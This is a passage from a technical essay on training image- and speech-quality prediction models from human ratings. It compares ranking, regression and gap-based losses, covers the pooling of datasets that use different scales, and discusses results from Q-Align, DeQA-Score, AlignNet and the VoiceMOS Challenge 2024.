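where P is the probability from the ratings. The loss is 0 when Q is also 0.81, 0.06 when Q is 0.5, and 0.22 when the model has the preference the wrong way round. Adding half a point to both ratings changes nothing.

This probability comes from ratings, not from direct choices between the two photographs. The ratings vary partly because some raters are stricter than others, and this difference would cancel out if one person judged both photographs side by side. People choosing directly would therefore probably pick B more than 81% of the time.

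The next table shows which training labels stay correct under three context effects, assuming that both items come from the same session.

| Training label | Every score shifts equally | The scale stretches | A neighbour reverses two close items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score or spread of ratings | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Gap between two items | Right | Wrong | Wrong |
| Order of two items | Right | Right | Wrong |

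No loss corrects the order effect in the last column. If two pictures deserve 3.0 and 3.2 and an order effect lowers the second to 2.9, the ranking loss trains the model on the wrong order. The first column also depends on the items being rated in the same session. If only photo A came from the harsh session, the gap would be 1.5 instead of 1.0. Taking pairs from the same dataset is therefore not enough if its sessions used different scales, as they did in the LIVE image database.

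### Earlier models

Some earlier models, including LPIPS (2018) and DreamSim (2023), learned from choices rather than ratings. People looked at a reference picture and two altered versions, then chose the version more like the reference, and the models learned to make the same choices. But these models measure how similar two pictures look, and many photographs and most synthetic voices have no original to compare with.

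Models that judge a single picture mostly learned from ratings. NIMA (2018) predicted the distribution of people's ratings across the scale. RankIQA (2017) used pairs made by artificially damaging pictures, since the more damaged version is nearly always worse. This method gives many reliable pairs, but only for faults that a program can produce.

### Models that answer in words

Recent image models start from a multimodal language model, which has already been trained on huge amounts of pictures and text. In *Q-Align*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked five such models to rate 1,168 photographs, and the models answered with words such as "good" at least 96% of the time. They therefore divided each dataset's score range into five equal parts and trained a model to answer "bad", "poor", "fair", "good" or "excellent". They number these words 1 to 5 and calculate a picture's score by averaging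 the numbers, weighted by the probability the model gives each word. A picture with 41% "excellent", 58% "good" and 1% "fair" scores about 4.4.

Models are usually scored by two correlations between their predictions and the ratings. Rank correlation is 1 when the model puts all the items in the raters' order and about 0 when the two orders are unrelated. Linear correlation also depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between items. Wu, Zhang and colleagues average the two. After training on the KonIQ photographs, a model trained to output words scored 0.94 on other KonIQ pictures, and a model trained to output numbers scored 0.92. On KADID, a set of artificially damaged pictures that neither model had trained on, the word model scored 0.68 and the number model 0.52.

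Converting average ratings into words such as "fair" and "good" discards information. The DeQA-Score paper (You et al.) gives the example of two images with average ratings of 3.38 and 3.49, which get different words because the border between "fair" and "good" falls between them. DeQA-Score instead learns a percentage for each word, taken from a bell curve with the mean and spread of the image's ratings. If the standard deviation is 0.7 for both images, their percentages are almost the same.

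| Average rating | Bad | Poor | Fair | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.38 | 0% | 10% | 46% | 38% | 5% |
| 3.49 | 0% | 8% | 43% | 42% | 7% |

Converting a score to a single word and back changes it by about 0.3 points on average, while converting it to percentages changes it by 0.01 to 0.02. The bell curve still only approximates how people's ratings spread (*Revisiting MLLM Based Image Quality Assessment*, 2025). After training on KonIQ, DeQA-Score reached a linear correlation of 0.89 on the unseen LIVE-Wild photographs, compared with 0.85 for Q-Align. Its correlation was only 0.47 on PIPAL, which contains pictures processed by other programs.

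The meaning of the words probably does not matter much. When You and colleagues replaced the five words with "car", "bus", "train", "plane" and "ship", the correlation on LIVE-Wild fell only from 0.90 to 0.89. The advantage over numbers may come mainly from choosing among five fixed answers rather than from imitating how people rate.

The standard collection for image aesthetics is AVA, with 236,000 training photographs. Q-Align's predictions have a rank correlation of 0.82 with the AVA ratings, compared with 0.72 for the Aesthetic Predictor from LAION, a group that publishes large image collections. Aesthetic and technical ratings are not interchangeable, since a version of Q-Align trained only on ratings of technical quality had a rank correlation of 0.21 with the AVA ratings.

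### Models trained to rank

In *VisualQuality-R1*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2025) treat picture quality as relative and train a multimodal model by reinforcement learning. The model writes a short assessment and a score for each picture six times. The program compares each score with the model's average score for each of the other pictures in the batch. Answers whose scores agree with the order of the human ratings earn a larger reward, and training makes them more likely.

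The comparison treats the picture with the higher average human rating as the certain winner, even if the averages are 3.51 and 3.50. Suppose that eight people rate each of two pictures, that each rating has random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 points, and that the true gap between the pictures is 0.2 points. The average ratings will then put the pictures in the wrong order 31% of the time. Training on ranks does not remove this error, because the ranks come from the same ratings.

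Wu, Zou and colleagues trained on KADID and tested on eight other datasets, which included phone photographs, sharpened pictures and AI-generated images. The average rank correlations were:

| Model | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Q-Align | 0.632 |
| The multimodal model before any training on ratings | 0.708 |
| DeQA-Score | 0.731 |
| Q-Insight, trained by regression | 0.766 |
| VisualQuality-R1, trained to rank | 0.777 |

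Most of the performance was there before the model was trained on ratings. Q-Insight and VisualQuality-R1 start from the same multimodal model, and the gap between them is only 0.011.

Li, Lin and colleagues got a different result. They trained on KonIQ and rewarded the model for reproducing the gaps between ratings, then compared this with ranking and regression on the same starting models. Averaging their results over the five datasets that the models had not trained on gives:

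| Training target | Smaller model, rank | Smaller model, linear | Larger model, rank | Larger model, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores (regression) | 0.781 | 0.793 | 0.767 | 0.777 |
| Order (ranking) | 0.767 | 0.754 | 0.757 | 0.713 |
| Gaps | 0.785 | 0.807 | 0.769 | 0.788 |

Ranking came last here, and it trailed by the widest margin on linear correlation, as we would expect because it discards the sizes of the gaps between ratings. Each team found that its own method did best, but the teams used different training data. The evidence therefore doesn't show that ranking generalises better than regression, and training on gaps raises rank correlation by only 0.002 to 0.004.

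In one of their examples, a model trained only on the gaps between ratings scored two unseen KADID images at 4.10 and 3.50. The images' average ratings were 2.96 and 2.32, so the model got the gap almost right but scored both images more than a point too high.

### Pooling datasets whose scales differ

Engineers want to combine datasets because each covers only some kinds of damage or voice. But the same score can mean different things in different datasets. Pieper and Voran (2024) describe in *AlignNet* one synthetic recording from the tests by Cooper and Yamagishi that scored between 1.8 and 4.5 depending on which other systems listeners heard. Only 4 to 12 people rated each recording, so some of that range is due to chance. A regression model trained on all the scores for such a recording can do no better than predict something near their average.

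One solution, used by You et al., is to draw both images of each pair from the same dataset, so the loss never compares scores on different scales. In their tests, adding this ranking loss to the percentage labels raised linear correlation from 0.472 to 0.495 on PIPAL and from 0.896 to 0.900 on LIVE-Wild. The gains on other datasets were similarly small.

Wu, Zou and colleagues tested pooling more directly by adding SPAQ, a set of phone photographs scored from 0 to 100, to KADID, which is scored from 1 to 5. SPAQ was also one of their eight test sets, so the comparison here excludes it. Over the other seven, the ranking model's rank correlation rose from 0.762 to 0.774. The regression model's fell from 0.751 to 0.738, even though its training scores were on a common range of 1 to 5. Wu, Zou and colleagues attribute the drop to the difference in scales. That may not be the whole cause, because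 the regression model improved on all three other sets of photographs and its largest drop was on AI-generated images.

A second solution is to learn how the scales relate. In AlignNet, the main network gives each recording a provisional score, and a very small second network converts that score to the scale of the dataset the recording came from. One dataset serves as the reference, and its scores pass through unchanged. The main network then no longer gets conflicting training targets when two datasets score the same recording differently. Pieper and Voran compared this method with three other ways of training on pooled data. The table shows the linear correlation over all the test recordings pooled together.

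| Training method | Nine smaller datasets | Four larger datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pooling | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Fitting a straight line for each dataset | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| Training on one dataset first, then on all | 0.84 | 0.94 |
| Training on one first, then on all with alignment | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Most of the gain came from training on one dataset first, without any alignment. A model can probably identify which dataset a recording comes from by the noise or the type of voice, and so learn each dataset's scale. That would not help with recordings from a new source, which Pieper and Voran did not test.

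To predict a score for a new recording, the user also has to choose a scale. The original AlignNet always uses the reference dataset's scale. *MOS-Bench* (2024) notes that this is a poor match when the reference contains telephone-style speech and the recording comes from a speech synthesiser, and proposes retrieving a suitable dataset for each recording. The predicted score is still on the scale of a past test.

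Pooling can also fail for reasons unrelated to scales. When You and colleagues added PIPAL to three other training datasets, their model's linear correlation with human ratings rose from 0.50 to 0.72 on PIPAL but fell from 0.90 to 0.86 on CSIQ, a set of artificially damaged pictures. They suspect that the kinds of damage in PIPAL differ too much from those in the other datasets.

### The right order with the wrong scores

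Cooper and Yamagishi's repeat ratings allow a rare test of whether a model trained on ratings from one context can predict ratings from another. Huang, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, asked teams to predict the new scores of the best 46 and the best 23 speech systems. The organisers supplied no ratings from the new tests, and the baseline model was trained only on ratings from the original test of 187 systems.

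The table also includes figures from *The T05 System for The VoiceMOS Challenge 2024*, by Baba, Nakata and colleagues (2024), who entered as team T05. "Typical error" is the square root of a system's average squared error, in points on the five-point scale.

| Source of the predictions | Rank correlation, best 46 | Typical error, best 46 | Rank correlation, best 23 | Typical error, best 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
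| Original human ratings | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.47 |
| Baseline model | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.77 |
| Team T01 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.36 |
| T05, contest entry | 0.94 | 0.27 | 0.79 | 0.24 |
| T05, predicting on the original scale | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.85 | 0.54 |

Team T01's scores were much closer to the new ratings than the baseline's, but it ranked the systems less accurately. A laboratory comparing two voices needs the right ranking, while a company that requires a minimum quality needs accurate scores. Huang, Fu and colleagues used rank correlation as the main measure because researchers mostly want rankings.

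Correlations alone don't show whether a model's scores are right, because adding a point to every prediction, or doubling every gap between predictions, changes neither linear nor rank correlation. Li, Lin and colleagues show that linear correlation depends only on how well the gaps between predictions match the gaps between ratings, apart from a common multiplier. A benchmark that reports only correlations therefore can't detect a uniform shift in the scores, which a ranking loss doesn't penalize either.

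The last two rows of the table show two versions of the same model design. For the contest, Baba and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new ratings of 95 of the better systems, collected without the weaker ones. For the later comparison, they trained it on ten datasets, with each rating's dataset as an input, and had it predict ratings on the scale of the original test. The later version's typical error for the best 46 systems was two and a half times larger, but its rank correlation was almost the same. We would expect this if the set effect mainly shifts and stretches the scale. But the two versions also differed in training, and the new ratings covered 3,610 recordings that probably included most of the test recordings, so the contest version may have partly memorized them.

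### How high a correlation can be

Raters disagree, so even a perfect model can't match their averages exactly. If a model knew the true quality of every item, its linear correlation with the ratings would be about

√[ V / (V + R/n) ]

where V is the variance of true quality across the items, R is the variance of each rater's random error, and n is the number of raters per item. With a random error of 0.8 points per rating, the limits are as follows.

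| Raters per item | Items that vary widely (standard deviation 1.0) | Items of similar quality (standard deviation 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 32 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

A correlation of 0.7 could therefore be mediocre on a varied dataset and nearly perfect on a uniform one. This may explain part of the difficulty that *Advancing Speech Quality Assessment Through Scientific Challenges and Open-source Activities* (2025) reports in ranking high-quality speech systems. For photographs, *NTIRE 2026 The 3rd Restore Any Image Model (RAIM) Challenge* (2026) asks models to choose the better of two good pictures, because single scores separate such pictures poorly.

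The limit comes from errors in the test ratings. Errors in the training ratings matter less, because a model learns from thousands of items and random errors partly cancel. In the speech contest, the baseline ordered the best 46 systems slightly better (0.75) than the original human ratings did (0.68), although it had learned from those ratings. Errors that many items share don't cancel, so a model learns them as if they were part of quality.

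### Filtering by a fixed score

Developers of image generators sometimes train only on pictures above a fixed predicted aesthetic score. This treats the score as an absolute measure, although the raters whose scores trained the predictor judged each picture among a particular mix of others. If predicted scores average 5.0 out of 10 with a standard deviation of 0.8, about 27% of pictures pass a cut-off of 5.5. If the raters had seen better pictures and marked everything half a point lower, only 11% would pass, although their ranking would be unchanged.

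Keeping the top fifth avoids this problem, since a shift doesn't change which pictures those are. But the top fifth of a poor collection may still be poor, and the predictions are imprecise. With a correlation of 0.72, like that of LAION's predictor on AVA, and scores that follow a bell curve, about 58% of the pictures the model places in its top fifth would also be in the raters' top fifth.

The filter would be easier to interpret if it compared pictures with known examples. *Adaptive Image Quality Assessment* (2024) presents Compare2Score, a model that estimates how likely a picture is to beat each of several fixed anchor pictures and computes a score from those probabilities. An engineer would still have to judge which anchor is just good enough, but could then keep the pictures likely to beat it.

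### Whether cleaner labels make better models

Several teams have tested whether removing scale differences between datasets helps. *Bias-Aware Loss for Training Image and Speech Quality Prediction Models* (Mittag, Zadtootaghaj and colleagues, 2021) estimates a straight line for each dataset during training and reports better predictions for both images and speech. Pieper and Voran also found that this method improved predictions for speech. Others first subtract each rater's bias, as in *Speech MOS multi-task learning and rater bias correction* (2022), but Pieper and Voran point out that this doesn't remove effects shared by the whole test.

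None of these experiments removes the influence of the previous item, though removing it would probably bring only a small gain in a well-run test. In the earlier example of eight raters, order effects accounted for only about 6% of the error variance in the average rating when each rater saw a different random order, and for about a third when all eight saw the same one. Even with a shared order, the model isn't given the previous item, so order effects act mostly as extra noise unless similar items tend to follow one another.

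To test this, researchers could train the same model twice, once on the raw ratings and once on corrected ones, and compare both models' predictions with new ratings in which every rater sees the items in a different order. Test ratings collected in the original fixed order would contain the same errors as the raw ratings, so the corrected model could score worse even if it were more accurate.
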